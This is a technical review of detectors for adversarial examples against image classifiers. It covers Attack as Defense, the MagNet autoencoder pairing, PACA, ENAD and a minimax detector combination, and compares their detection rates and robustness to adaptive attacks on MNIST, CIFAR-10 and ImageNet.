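Attack as Defense is a small-distortion detector for image classifiers. It runs an adversarial attack on every input and counts the steps needed to change the classifier's label. If the attack needs few steps, the detector flags the input as adversarial. *Attack as Defense* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2021) paired this detector with one of MagNet's autoencoders, and no adversarial example in the paper's MNIST test got past both. The paper also paired the detector with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from adversarial examples as well as clean images. The group published an extended journal version, *Attack as Detection* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues), in 2024.

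### Testing an input by attacking it

Training keeps reducing the classifier's error on clean images, which tends to leave those images far from the boundaries between classes. Most attacks search for the smallest change that works, so their adversarial examples lie just across a boundary. Another small change should therefore change an adversarial example's label again but leave a clean image's label the same.

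Zhao and colleagues first checked this with the CLEVER score, which estimates the smallest perturbation that would change an input's label. The table shows the average score for clean images divided by the average for adversarial ones. The JSMA attack makes large changes to a few influential pixels.

| Attack | MNIST, 2021 version | CIFAR-10, 2021 version | MNIST, journal version |
|---|---|---|---|
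| FGSM | 33 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| BIM | 139 | 12 | 3.1 |
| JSMA | 65 | 30 | 23 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 8,893 | 770 | about 70 |

Clean images were more robust in every case, but the size of the gap is uncertain. For the journal version, Zhao and colleagues trained a new MNIST classifier of the same design and used default attack settings. The average score for clean digits was about 1/500 of the 2021 figure, and the ratios shrank too. A different norm or pixel scale could explain the lower scores but not all of the change in the ratios.

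Calculating a CLEVER score took about 450 seconds for an MNIST image and 1,150 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, far too long for a detector. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the attack cost, the number of steps an attack needs to change the label. FGSM is unsuitable because it always takes one step. They chose four attacks that take many small steps: BIM, a version of BIM that measures distortion in L2, JSMA, and a decision-based attack, which sees only the predicted label. BIM usually worked best on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

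Attack cost is related to the margin, but the margin also depends on the scale of the classifier's scores. The journal version gives the example of a training method that can make the scores 100 times larger without making the classifier more robust. The margin would then also be 100 times larger, but a perturbation of the same size would still change the label.

### Setting the threshold

The simpler version of the detector needs only clean images. The defender attacks a set of them, records the mean cost μ and the standard deviation σ, and converts the cost α of each new input to a Z-score:

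z = (α − μ) / σ

The detector flags the input if z is below −1.28. In a bell curve, 10% of values fall below that point, so the detector should flag about 10% of clean images. If the costs do not follow a bell curve, the defender first applies a standard transformation to bring them closer to one.

For example, suppose BIM needs 148 steps on average to change the label of a clean digit, with a standard deviation of 20. The threshold is then 148 − 1.28 × 20, or about 122 steps. An input that changes label after 16 steps has a Z-score of −6.6, so the detector flags it. An input that changes label after 140 steps has a Z-score of −0.4 and passes. The threshold of 122 and the means of 148 for clean digits and 16 for adversarial ones come from one of Zhao and colleagues' MNIST tests. The standard deviation is an assumption consistent with those figures.

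A second version measures how hard the input is to attack, finds the 100 images with the closest values among 1,000 clean and 1,000 adversarial ones, and classifies the input by majority vote. It was slightly more accurate on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but needs adversarial examples in advance.

The defender can also run all four attacks and let the resulting detectors vote. These are the journal version's MNIST results with the −1.28 threshold:

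| Votes needed to flag an input | Clean images flagged | Adversarial examples flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the OR rule) | 25.2% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 5.2% | 98.7% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 93.5% |
| 4 | 0% | 72.9% |

Adding up the second column gives an average of 0.31 votes against a clean image, so each of the four detectors flagged about 7.8% of clean images on average. The OR rule could have flagged at most 31% and flagged 25%, so the detectors' false alarms overlapped surprisingly little, even though all four measure nearly the same thing. The false alarms of a very different detector would probably overlap even less with theirs.

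The detector is slowest on clean images because they take the most steps to attack. On CIFAR-10, BIM needed an average of 65 steps for a clean image and 14 for an adversarial one. Each step took about 16 milliseconds, so checking a clean image took about a second. The defender can save time by stopping once the count reaches the threshold, because the input has then passed the check.

### How well it detects ordinary attacks

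The table shows the AUROC when the detector uses BIM. The two CIFAR-10 columns are for different classifiers, with accuracies of 80.3% and 90.5% on clean test images.

| Attack to detect | MNIST | CIFAR-10, weaker classifier | CIFAR-10, stronger classifier | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| JSMA | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.97 |

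The worst result was for FGSM with the weaker CIFAR-10 classifier. The other three versions of the detector did no better, with AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.70. An older detector, which examines how an input's internal features are spread among those of its neighbours, reached 0.79.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the weak detection to the classifier's accuracy of only 80%, which leaves many clean images close to a decision boundary, so the attack costs of clean and adversarial images overlap. With the stronger classifier, the AUROC for FGSM rose to 0.90 at the same L-infinity limit of 0.05, which supports this explanation.

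The other reason is probably that FGSM always uses the full distortion limit, so it can carry an image well past the boundary. The CLEVER scores fit this explanation, since clean CIFAR-10 images were only 1.4 times as robust as FGSM examples but 770 times as robust as Carlini-Wagner examples. MagNet showed the opposite pattern on CIFAR-10, detecting FGSM better than Carlini-Wagner, which suggests that MagNet and Attack as Defense could complement each other.

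The journal version also gives detection rates for the four detectors together, with two votes needed to flag an input.

| Dataset | Clean images flagged | FGSM | JSMA | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 5.2% | 99.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-10, stronger classifier | 9.8% | 70.8% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 78.9% |
| ImageNet | 11.8% | 97.2% | 100% | 99.4% | 96.4% |

On CIFAR-10, about three in ten FGSM examples and two in ten Carlini-Wagner examples went undetected, even though the detectors flagged nearly one in ten clean images. Detection rates at 1% false positives would be lower. On MNIST, a threshold of −2 reduced false positives from 5.2% to 1.2%, but it also reduced the average detection rate from 98.7% to 86%. In all these tests, the attacker was unaware of the detector.

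### Why confident adversarial examples escape

An attacker can make an adversarial example take more steps to attack by moving it further past the decision boundary, for example with a higher κ in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The wrong class then has a larger lead, which the detector's own attack must overcome before the label changes.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on 100 images from each dataset:

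| κ | MNIST, steps to change the label | MNIST, L2 distortion | CIFAR-10, steps to change the label | CIFAR-10, L2 distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.4 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 10.4 | 1.91 | 8.5 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 20.3 | 2.11 | 17.2 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 31.3 | 2.32 | 24.5 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 42.6 | 2.53 | about 34 | 0.99 |

With κ = 0, the label usually changes on the first step. On MNIST, each increase of 1 in κ adds about five steps and 0.1 to the L2 distortion. If that pattern continued, an example would need a κ of about 23 to reach the threshold of 122 steps, and its distortion would be about 4.1, or 2.4 times the distortion at κ = 0. Carlini and Wagner thought people would begin to notice changes to MNIST digits at about 3.8. The estimate of 4.1 is rough because the threshold may come from a different MNIST classifier, but it suggests that evading the detector on MNIST requires a visible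 change.

CIFAR-10 is less favourable to the defender. At κ = 8, the average attack cost of about 34 steps almost equals a threshold of 35 that Zhao and colleagues used with their stronger CIFAR-10 classifier, which allowed up to 26% false positives. A threshold that allowed only 10% would be lower and so easier to reach. The distortion at κ = 8 is again about 2.4 times the starting value, but still only 0.99. Carlini and Wagner altered CIFAR-10 images by an average of 1.1 and found that they still looked normal. An attacker might therefore get past the attack-cost test on CIFAR-10 without making a visible change.

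The detector may be even easier to evade on ImageNet. BIM took an average of one step to change the label of an adversarial example and four to change the label of a clean image, so Zhao and colleagues set the threshold at two. An attacker would only need an example that keeps its label for two or three steps of BIM at that step size. Their 2021 tests of adaptive attacks did not include ImageNet.

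A larger lead requires more distortion, but extra distortion doesn't guarantee one. Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, attacked CIFAR-10 images with LocalSearch, which changes a few pixels by large amounts. The average L2 distortion was 5.8, but a second attack with BIM needed a change of only 0.03 to switch the label again. A large but inefficient perturbation can therefore leave an image very close to a boundary, where both kinds of detector may flag it. For a small-distortion detector, the attacks that matter most use the extra distortion to move the image away from the boundary.

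The journal version includes another case in which wrongly classified images are hard to attack. In a backdoor attack, someone tampers with the training data so that a small marker in an image triggers a chosen label. Zhao and colleagues found that MNIST images with such a marker had CLEVER scores about twice those of clean images. A detector that flags only images that are easy to attack would miss them, so the group built a separate test for images that are unusually hard to attack.

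### The autoencoder pairing on MNIST

To catch high-confidence adversarial examples, Zhao and colleagues added a trained autoencoder from MagNet, which flags an image when the autoencoder's reconstruction differs too much from the original. They attacked MNIST images with the Carlini-Wagner attack, raising κ from 0 to 20 and allowing an L2 distortion of up to 8.4, which is equivalent to changing all 784 pixels by 0.3. For the Attack as Defense part of the detector, they used only BIM and the Z-score rule.

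| κ | Get past the attack-cost test | Get past the autoencoder | Get past both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | about 21% | 0% |
| 15 | 0% | – | 0% |
| 20 | about 3% | 0% | 0% |

Without any defence, the attack always succeeded. Attack as Defense alone stopped every example up to κ = 15, while the autoencoder alone caught more examples as κ rose. Together, they stopped every example.

The results show the expected opposite trends, but the autoencoder added little. For κ up to 15, the attack-cost test would have stopped every example on its own, and at κ = 20 the autoencoder was needed for only about 3%. By the rough estimate above, examples at κ = 20 took about 105 steps to attack on average, just below the threshold, so the experiment seems to have ended where the attack-cost test was starting to fail. At a higher κ, the autoencoder would have had to catch most of the examples. It might well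 have done so for this attack, since it already caught every example at κ = 20.

MNIST also suits the autoencoder unusually well, probably because plain black backgrounds are easy to copy. The autoencoder caught about 79% of examples even at κ = 0, where a large-distortion detector should be weakest. Zhao and colleagues did not test it on CIFAR-10, where images vary more and attacks need less distortion.

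On CIFAR-10, the two detectors might leave a gap in the middle of the κ range, as MagNet's reformer and detectors did. If the attack-cost test stops working at a κ of about 8 and the autoencoder starts working only at a higher κ, attacks with κ between those values could pass both. The MNIST tests cannot show whether this happens.

#### False positives

Zhao and colleagues did not report how many clean images the combined detector rejects. The attack-cost threshold should reject about 10%, and the autoencoder can only add to that, since an image is rejected if either detector flags it. If the autoencoder kept MagNet's MNIST limit of 0.1%, the total would be between 10% and 10.1%. However, they describe the autoencoder's threshold only as "different", so how many more images it rejects is unknown.

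Most of the false alarms would probably come from the attack-cost test, and reducing them would make evasion easier. In the worked example, reducing the false-positive rate to 1% lowers the threshold from 122 steps to about 101. An attacker then needs a κ of about 19 instead of 23 to reach the threshold, and the distortion falls from 4.1 to 3.7. The autoencoder would have to stop more of the attacks, and its results at κ = 20 suggest that it could if the attacker doesn't try to evade it.

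#### An attacker who also targets the autoencoder

The attack was adapted to only one of the two detectors. Raising κ was meant to evade the attack-cost test, but the attack did nothing to keep the autoencoder's reconstruction error low. The distortion therefore grew in whatever way helped fool the classifier, and the autoencoder detected it.

Carlini and Wagner's attack on MagNet did target the autoencoder, but Attack as Defense would probably detect its examples, because they used κ = 1, which should add only a few attack steps. The autoencoder detects Zhao and colleagues' high-κ examples for a similar reason, since they did not design the attack to evade it. A proper test would both use a κ of about 25 and penalise reconstruction error. The attacker would have to find a large change that the autoencoder copies well, which could take much more distortion than evading either detector alone.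 Zhao and colleagues did not run this test, so their 0% does not show how much distortion an attacker needs to evade the pair.

The elastic-net attack, which worked best against MagNet at κ = 15, offers a simpler test. Attack as Defense would probably catch the examples made at that κ, since it caught every Carlini-Wagner example made at the same κ. At κ = 25, both Attack as Defense and the autoencoder might miss the elastic-net examples.

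### Can an attacker target the cost score directly?

Zhao and colleagues also considered an attack that adds a penalty whenever the cost of attacking the example is too low:

J′(x) = J(x) + β · max(required cost − attack cost(x), 0)

Here J is the attack's original objective and β sets the weight of the penalty. Attack as Defense calls this attack "infeasible if not impossible" and does not run it. It gives two reasons. The attack cost is a count of steps, so it has no usable gradient. Without a gradient, an attacker would have to run a complete attack inside every step of the main one, which would take too much computation.

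The first reason has the same flaw as MixDefense's claim about missing gradients. An attacker can replace the count with a related score that changes smoothly, such as the wrong class's remaining lead after 30 steps of BIM. For example, two altered images may both change label on step 40, which gives them the same count. If the wrong class still leads by 3 points after 30 steps in one image and by only 2 in the other, the attacker can tell which image is more robust and adjust the pixels to increase that lead. BIM uses only the sign of each gradient, and the sign also changes in jumps, but the attacker can replace it with a smooth function too.

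The computation also looks manageable. In the journal version, each BIM step on MNIST takes about 2.1 milliseconds, so 122 steps take about a quarter of a second, and 1,000 repetitions would take a little over four minutes per image. Calculating gradients through all the steps would take longer, perhaps several times as long, but Zhao and colleagues spent about 450 seconds on each CLEVER score for MNIST. An attacker who needs only a few successful images could easily spend that long.

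The attacker may not need to use the cost score, because the table shows that increasing κ, a standard attack setting, steadily raises the cost. Attacking the score directly would mainly help find examples that reach the same cost with less distortion. If it could do that, the distortions in the table would overstate how hard the detector is to evade.

Running several attacks as detectors would make evasion harder, because an example would have to withstand both changes to a few pixels and small changes across the whole image. Zhao and colleagues expected that an attacker would struggle to evade all the detectors at once, but their adaptive tests used only BIM. Raising κ might evade all four, because all four attacks should take longer on an example farther from the decision boundary.

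### Pairing with adversarial training on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, Zhao and colleagues used adversarial training instead of an autoencoder. They ran the same Carlini-Wagner attack on a published classifier trained on PGD examples, and counted an attack as successful only if its L2 distortion was at most 1.6. That is roughly the distortion from changing each of an image's 3,072 values by 0.03.

| κ | Attack success, adversarial training alone | Attack success with the attack-cost test |
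|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 0% |
| 10 | 21% | at most 3% |
| 15 or more | 0% | 0% |

The two defences complement each other here. A classifier trained on adversarial examples takes more distortion to fool, so raising κ quickly brings the attacker to the limit. At low κ, many attacks stay within the limit, but they end close to a boundary and the attack-cost test catches them. Adversarial training may also improve the test by moving clean images further from the boundaries, which would reduce the overlap that Zhao and colleagues blamed for the weak FGSM results.

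This is arguably stronger evidence than the autoencoder result, because adversarial training adds no separate detector for the attacker to evade. An attack that gets past the attack-cost test must also fool the more robust classifier. However, the success rates come from one attack, and a better one might reach the same lead with less distortion.

The zeros at κ = 15 and above also depend on the distortion limit of 1.6. The attacks failed because they needed more distortion than the limit allowed, not because a detector flagged them. With a higher limit, some would presumably succeed. Zhao and colleagues argue that the changes would then be visible, and they show an altered image of an aeroplane that contains the outline of a cat. They did not test this with human observers or add a large-distortion detector to catch such images.

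The attack-cost test also flags about 10% of clean images, and adversarial training usually lowers the classifier's accuracy on them. Zhao and colleagues did not report the combined effect on clean images. The journal version's introduction repeats the main results for both pairings, in which attack success fell from 100% to 0% on MNIST and from 72% to 0% on CIFAR-10.

### Detection rates in a 2026 study

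Morimoto and colleagues used Attack as Defense as the first stage of a system meant to recover an adversarial example's original label. Once the detector flags an input, the system attacks it again until the label changes, and takes the new label as the answer. This is useful when rejecting an input is not enough, such as when a self-driving car has to identify a damaged road sign.

They trained their own classifiers and followed the 2021 setup for the detector. The table gives their results with the Z-score rule, and its last column is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly flagged.

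| Dataset | Attack used by the detector | FGSM | BIM | JSMA | Carlini-Wagner | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | BIM | 100% | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 13.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM | 81.2% | 99.7% | 95.6% | 99.6% | 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | BIM, L2 version | 83.4% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 99.6% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | JSMA | 84.3% | 99.9% | 97.1% | 100% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Decision-based | 52.4% | 96.1% | 65.1% | 96.7% | 3.6% |
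| ImageNet | BIM | 100% | 99.9% | 100% | 97.5% | 12.4% |

These results broadly confirm the original ones for attackers who are unaware of the detector. FGSM on CIFAR-10 is still the hardest attack to detect, with detection rates between 52% and 84%. The lowest rate comes with the fewest false positives, so part of the difference between the detectors is due to how strict their thresholds are. If Morimoto and colleagues kept the original threshold of −1.28, the intended 10% false positive rate did not carry over well to new classifiers.

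Attacking the adversarial images a second time also produced results that support the idea behind the detector. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini-Wagner attack changed images by an average of 0.157 in L2, and BIM then needed a change of only about 0.0005 to switch the label again, almost always back to the original. The second attack recovered the original label less often when the first targeted a class to which the classifier assigned a low probability. FGSM needed an average distortion of 9.2 to reach the fifth most likely class, and attacking those images again recovered the original label only 12% of the time.

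False alarms do more harm in this system than in one that only rejects inputs. When the detector flags a correctly classified image, the second attack replaces the right label with a wrong one. With BIM as the detector on CIFAR-10, the full system gave the correct label for about 89% of adversarial examples, but it mislabelled 13.4% of the clean images that the classifier had labelled correctly.

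## Detectors that learn to combine several signals

Most of the combinations described so far use the OR rule. Several groups have instead trained a model to weigh the signals together, an approach called learned fusion.

### One stream for pixels and one for gradients

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Examples Detection Beyond Image Space*, built PACA, a detector with two neural networks, or streams. They had compared 500 clean images with adversarial ones and found that the classifier's confidence rose with distortion. The wrong class scored only slightly above the others after DDN, an attack designed to make a very small L2 change, but far above them after PGD. The best earlier detector, which used features from steganalysis, detected PGD examples almost perfectly but did poorly on DDN. Chen and colleagues therefore designed one stream to detect traces of an attack in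 the pixels and the other to detect signs of low confidence.

The image stream receives the image itself. The gradient stream receives a map of how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's confidence in its own prediction. To make this map, PACA calculates

L = −log p

where p is the probability of the predicted class. It then works out how L would respond to a tiny change in each pixel, and keeps the size of each response but not its direction. With only two classes, the responses are

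∇L = (1 − p)(∇z₂ − ∇z₁)

where z₁ is the predicted class's score, z₂ is the other class's score, and ∇ stands for the response to each pixel. If the predicted class leads by 0.2 points, p is 55% and the first factor is 0.45. If it leads by 7 points, p is 99.9% and the factor is about 0.0009. With the same second factor, the map for the narrow lead would be about 500 times as strong.

The second factor depends on how the classifier uses each pixel, and this extra information seems to help. A small network given only the class scores was 76% accurate on DDN, compared with 91% for the gradient stream alone.

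Both streams have the same design, which borrows from steganalysis networks. The early layers of PACA avoid averaging neighbouring values, as ordinary image classifiers often do, because averaging would blur away a faint perturbation. Shortcut connections carry the faint signal past some of the layers, and the last stage measures how features vary together as well as how strong they are. Each stream produces scores for "clean" and "adversarial", and PACA adds the two streams' scores. The training data contain both clean and attacked images. Chen and colleagues suggest starting from a network that already detects large perturbations to speed up training.

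They tested PACA on ImageNet and on Caltech-256, a set of about 30,000 photographs in 256 categories. The table shows accuracy on a mix of clean and attacked images.

| Attack | PACA, ImageNet | Steganalysis features, ImageNet | PACA, Caltech-256 | Steganalysis features, Caltech-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SF (L1) | 98.3% | 53.4% | 97.2% | 82.8% |
| Elastic-net (L1) | 89.2% | 74.8% | 90.7% | 83.5% |
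| DDN (L2) | 91.5% | 65.6% | 97.3% | 78.1% |
| Carlini-Wagner (L2), κ = 1 | 96.1% | 87.2% | 98.0% | 97.6% |
| PGD (L-infinity), 0.03 | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% | 99.8% |

PACA did much better than its rival on the faint attacks and practically as well on PGD. The paper doesn't report false positives separately. If half the images were clean, 89.2% accuracy means the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to about 22%.

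Removing one stream at a time shows what each contributes. These are the ImageNet results:

| Streams used | DDN | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient only | 91.1% | 68.5% |
| Image only | 76.2% | 92.2% |
| Both | 91.5% | 96.1% |

Using both streams added only 0.4 points on DDN and 3.9 on Carlini-Wagner over the better single stream for each attack. The main benefit is that one design handles both attacks, which neither stream does well alone. The elastic-net attack was the hardest to detect, according to Chen and colleagues because its perturbations are slight but its confidence is not very low. MagNet had a similar gap at medium κ, and the elastic-net attack also got past it most often. Chen and colleagues did not vary κ or test the separate streams on the elastic-net attack, so it's unclear how wide their detector's gap is.

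The perturbations were also extremely small. The Carlini-Wagner examples on ImageNet had an average L2 distortion of 0.143. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this equals changing every value by about a tenth of one brightness level on the 0 to 255 scale. An ordinary image file stores only whole levels, so saving the image would erase the change unless the attack had concentrated it in a few pixels. A detector tested on unsaved images might also learn to recognise fractional brightness levels instead of the attack. The paper does not mention rounding, so it rules out neither possibility.

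#### An attacker who knows about PACA

Chen and colleagues also ran a white-box attack on the classifier and the detector together. They added a penalty for detection to the Carlini-Wagner attack, which then minimised

‖d‖ + classifier term + detector term

where d is the perturbation.

| Dataset | Success, attack on classifier only | Success, attack on both | Mean L2, classifier only | Mean L2, both |
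|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.8% | 7.0% | 0.143 | 0.159 |
| Caltech-256 | 77.5% | 8.9% | 0.146 | 0.160 |

The success rates in the second column are close to the classifiers' accuracies of 78% and 79%. These success rates are probably out of all test images, including those the classifiers already got wrong. If so, the original attack almost always worked.

The drop to 7% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the distortion rose by only about a tenth and was still far too small to see. A determined attacker would have allowed more distortion. The formula also gives all three terms equal weight, whereas Carlini and Wagner adjusted the weights as they attacked MagNet. The gradient stream requires the attacker to calculate how the gradient map changes with each pixel, which is possible, but the paper does not explain how the attack did it. The result shows that one fairly simple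 adaptive attack failed, but it does not give a reliable estimate of the distortion needed to evade PACA.

### Three detectors joined by logistic regression

ENAD combines existing detectors instead of training one large network. Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues (2021), in *Unity is strength*, chose three detectors that measure how unusual an image looks inside the classifier. Each gives a separate score for several hidden layers:

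- The Mahalanobis detector measures the distance from an image's features to the average for the nearest class. It scales this by the normal variation in each direction, so a small deviation counts heavily where clean images hardly vary.
- The one-class detector learns a boundary around the features of the training images and scores an input by its position relative to that boundary.
- The third detector uses local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), which depends on how the distances to the nearest clean images are spread.

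The formula for LID is

LID = −1 / [(1/k) Σ log(rᵢ / r_max)]

where the sum runs over the k nearest clean images, rᵢ is the distance to each and r_max is the largest of these distances. If three neighbours are at distances of 1, 2 and 4, the LID is about 1.4. If they are at 3.6, 3.8 and 4, it is about 19. A high value means that the input is almost equally far from all its neighbours, which is more common for adversarial examples.

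ENAD's three detectors all look for unusual features, so it doesn't pair a large-distortion detector with a small-distortion one. Craighero and colleagues hoped that different measurements of the same features would still catch different attacks.

Logistic regression turns the scores into a probability that the image is adversarial:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + Σ wᵢsᵢ)))

Each sᵢ is one detector's score for one layer. A classifier with four such layers has 12 scores. Training sets b and the weights wᵢ using equal numbers of clean, noisy and adversarial images. The noisy images count as normal, so a detector that flags any random noise would do badly.

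#### Overlap and gain on known attacks

Craighero and colleagues tested two classifier designs, DenseNet and ResNet, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They used four attacks on each combination of classifier and dataset (FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner), for a total of 24 tests.

The detectors caught mostly the same adversarial examples, but they differed on a substantial number. They differed most on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner examples. In one SVHN test, LID caught 4,168 Carlini-Wagner examples that the one-class detector missed, while the one-class detector caught 7,680 that LID missed. Such counts can exaggerate how well detectors complement each other, because the comparison doesn't hold their false-positive rates equal. A detector that flags more inputs of every kind will also catch more adversarial examples that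 another detector misses.

When Craighero and colleagues trained and tested on the same attack, ENAD had the highest AUROC in 22 of the 24 tests, including one tie. It beat the best single detector in each test by an average of 1.8 percentage points on DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner, but by only 0.3 on FGSM and BIM, where the single detectors were already close to 100%. The largest gain, from 85.2% to 89.4%, was for DeepFool on CIFAR-10.

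Two detectors were enough for most of this gain. On DenseNet, leaving out the Mahalanobis detector changed the AUROC for DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner by less than half a point. It adds little because it rescales the features in a similar way to the one-class detector, so their scores are closely related.

#### Fitted on FGSM, tested on other attacks

In a harder experiment, Craighero and colleagues used only FGSM to choose the settings and weights, then tested on the other three attacks. ENAD now had the highest AUROC in only 7 of 18 tests, compared with 9 for the one-class detector alone and 2 for the Mahalanobis detector. On average, ENAD scored about 3 points lower than the one-class detector.

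Here are four of the results. The last column shows how ENAD did when it was fitted on the attack being tested.

| Test | LID | Mahalanobis | One-class | ENAD | ENAD, fitted on this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 31.5% | 98.1% | 95.8% | 60.3% | 99.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner, DenseNet, SVHN | 84.6% | 94.3% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
| DeepFool, ResNet, SVHN | 67.4% | 69.3% | 75.1% | 69.0% | 96.2% |
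| Carlini-Wagner, ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 76.2% | 88.7% | 87.6% | 91.5% | 94.1% |

In the first row, two of the detectors recognised nearly all the BIM examples, but the combination did little better than guessing. LID's AUROC was well below 50%, so it scored BIM examples as more normal than clean images. The weights chosen for FGSM apparently gave LID enough influence to cancel out the other two detectors.

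Suppose FGSM examples score 1 on each of two detectors and clean images score 0 on both. A fitted model might add the scores and flag any total above 1, which leaves some room for noise on either side. If examples from a new attack score 1.2 and −0.5, the total is 0.7 and the model misses them. The OR rule with a threshold of 0.5 for each detector would flag them, because the first score is above 0.5.

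Craighero and colleagues describe ENAD and the one-class detector as robust against unknown attacks, since one of the two came first in almost every test. That is accurate, but a defender facing an unknown attack would not know which to use. They acknowledge that the best weights depend on the attack. On DenseNet, for example, the middle layers were most useful against FGSM and the last layer against BIM. They suggest averaging or voting as alternatives.

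Nobody attacked the whole system in these tests. Craighero and colleagues expected that an attacker would struggle to fool such different detectors at once, but they left adaptive attacks to future work.

### Choosing weights for the worst case

*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) combined detectors without fitting any weights to attack data. Granese also led the earlier work on MEAD, which showed that detectors often fail when they must catch several attacks on the same image.

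The 2023 system uses four small networks that receive only the classifier's class scores. Granese and colleagues trained each network on PGD examples made with a different attack objective. The cross-entropy objective pushes the image away from its correct class. The Kullback-Leibler and Fisher-Rao objectives push the class probabilities away from those of the clean image. The Gini objective makes the probabilities as even as possible, so it tends to produce low-confidence examples.

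Detectors trained on one objective can be useless against another. The Gini detector caught none of the examples from one strong PGD attack that used the Fisher-Rao objective. This is another case of low-confidence and high-confidence examples needing different detectors, but here all four detectors use the same input and differ only in training.

#### How the weights work

For each new image, every detector k gives a probability qₖ that the image is adversarial. The combined probability is a weighted average:

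q = Σ wₖqₖ

For each image, the system chooses the weights that minimise the largest value of D(qₖ, q), the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the combined probability to that of any one detector. This *minimax* rule has the same effect as assuming that the least favourable detector is right and keeping the combined probability as close as possible to that detector's.

For a yes-or-no question, the divergence grows as qₖ moves away from q in either direction. The largest divergence therefore belongs to the detector with the lowest or highest probability, and the other detectors don't affect the result. If the four probabilities are 2%, 10%, 30% and 98%, the combined probability is 50%, halfway between the extremes. A plain average would give 35%.

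This makes a single confident alarm harder to outvote. However, a single confident "clean" verdict also lowers the result, which does not happen under the OR rule. Nothing in the calculation indicates which extreme is correct. The method also only limits how far the result can be from the outputs of the detectors in the pool, so it gives no guarantee for an attack that all of them miss.

#### When every attack on an image must be caught

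Granese and colleagues used the evaluation from MEAD, in which a detector succeeds on an image only if it flags every attack that fools the classifier. Clean images are scored as usual. With an L-infinity limit of 0.125, for example, there are up to 13 attacks per image (FGSM, BIM and PGD with four objectives each, plus Square). If a detector caught each of the 13 attacks 95% of the time and its misses were independent, it would catch all 13 on only 51% of images.

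They compared the combination with NSS, a detector that looks for unnatural image statistics and had done best in the MEAD tests. The table shows some of the CIFAR-10 results. The fourth column is the share of clean images that the combination wrongly flags when it catches 95% of attacked ones.

| Attacks on each image | Limit | Combination, AUROC | Clean images flagged | NSS, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
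| PGD, four objectives | L2, 0.25 | 57.1% | 90.5% | 53.2% |
| PGD, four objectives | L2, 1 | 91.4% | 26.4% | 76.4% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | L-infinity, 0.031 | 82.3% | 59.7% | 83.0% |
| FGSM, BIM and PGD | L-infinity, 0.25 | 95.9% | 8.8% | 97.3% |
| FGSM, BIM, PGD and Square | L-infinity, 0.125 | 88.9% | 40.8% | 9.4% |
| Carlini-Wagner | L2 | 53.4% | 92.2% | 56.4% |

The combination beat NSS in most groups, and its results varied less. But it was hardly better than guessing against some small perturbations. At a perturbation limit of 0.031 (about 8/255), it had to reject about 60% of clean images to catch 95% of attacked ones, so it would be impractical at that detection rate.

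The results at the limit of 8/255 also show that catching every attack is harder than catching a single one. When Granese and colleagues tested the 12 attacks in that group one at a time, the AUROC was between 89.2% and 99.1%, but for the whole group it was 82.3%.

The largest advantage over NSS, almost 80 points, came from one attack, Square. NSS scored Square examples as more normal than clean images, with an AUROC of 9.4% on Square alone. Adding 12 attacks that NSS handled well left its score for the group at 9.4%. One attack that a detector handles very badly can therefore determine its score in this kind of evaluation, which is useful for finding weaknesses but can exaggerate the average difference between two detectors.

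The results also depended on the distortion limit used in training. Lowering it from 0.125 to 0.031 raised the AUROC for DeepFool from 81.9% to 91.1%, but reduced it from 95.9% to 72.0% for the L-infinity attacks at 0.25. The four objectives add variety in confidence, but each system is still trained at one distortion limit. Detectors trained at several limits might cover a wider range.

#### Adding a different kind of detector

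The method accepts any detector that outputs a probability, so Granese and colleagues added a fifth, NSS. This raised the AUROC at 8/255 from 82.3% to 89.9%, which is also higher than NSS achieved alone. At a 95% detection rate, the share of clean images flagged fell from about 60% to 34%.

Adding feature squeezing to the original four detectors helped with small perturbations, raising the AUROC from 57.1% to 76.0% for PGD at an L2 limit of 0.25, and from 53.4% to 86.4% for Carlini-Wagner. This is good evidence for pairing different kinds of detector, although feature squeezing alone did better than the original four in these cases and may account for most of the gain. Granese and colleagues added each detector only where it had outperformed the original four, so the results don't show whether a fifth detector makes the combination worse on other attacks, as LID did in ENAD.

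None of these attacks targeted the detectors. When the attacks also targeted all four detectors, the AUROC for L-infinity attacks at 0.25 fell from 95.9% to as low as 36.5%. Granese and colleagues presented their method as a way to combine detectors and did not claim that it solves the problem of adaptive attacks.

### More known attacks or unknown ones

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection*, found a similar gap in detectors of small-distortion examples. Many of these detectors rely on one harmless change to the image, such as smoothing, rotation or added noise, but no single change worked against every attack tested. They therefore trained a neural network, AdvJudge, to combine the scores from nine changes, and reported a much higher detection rate.

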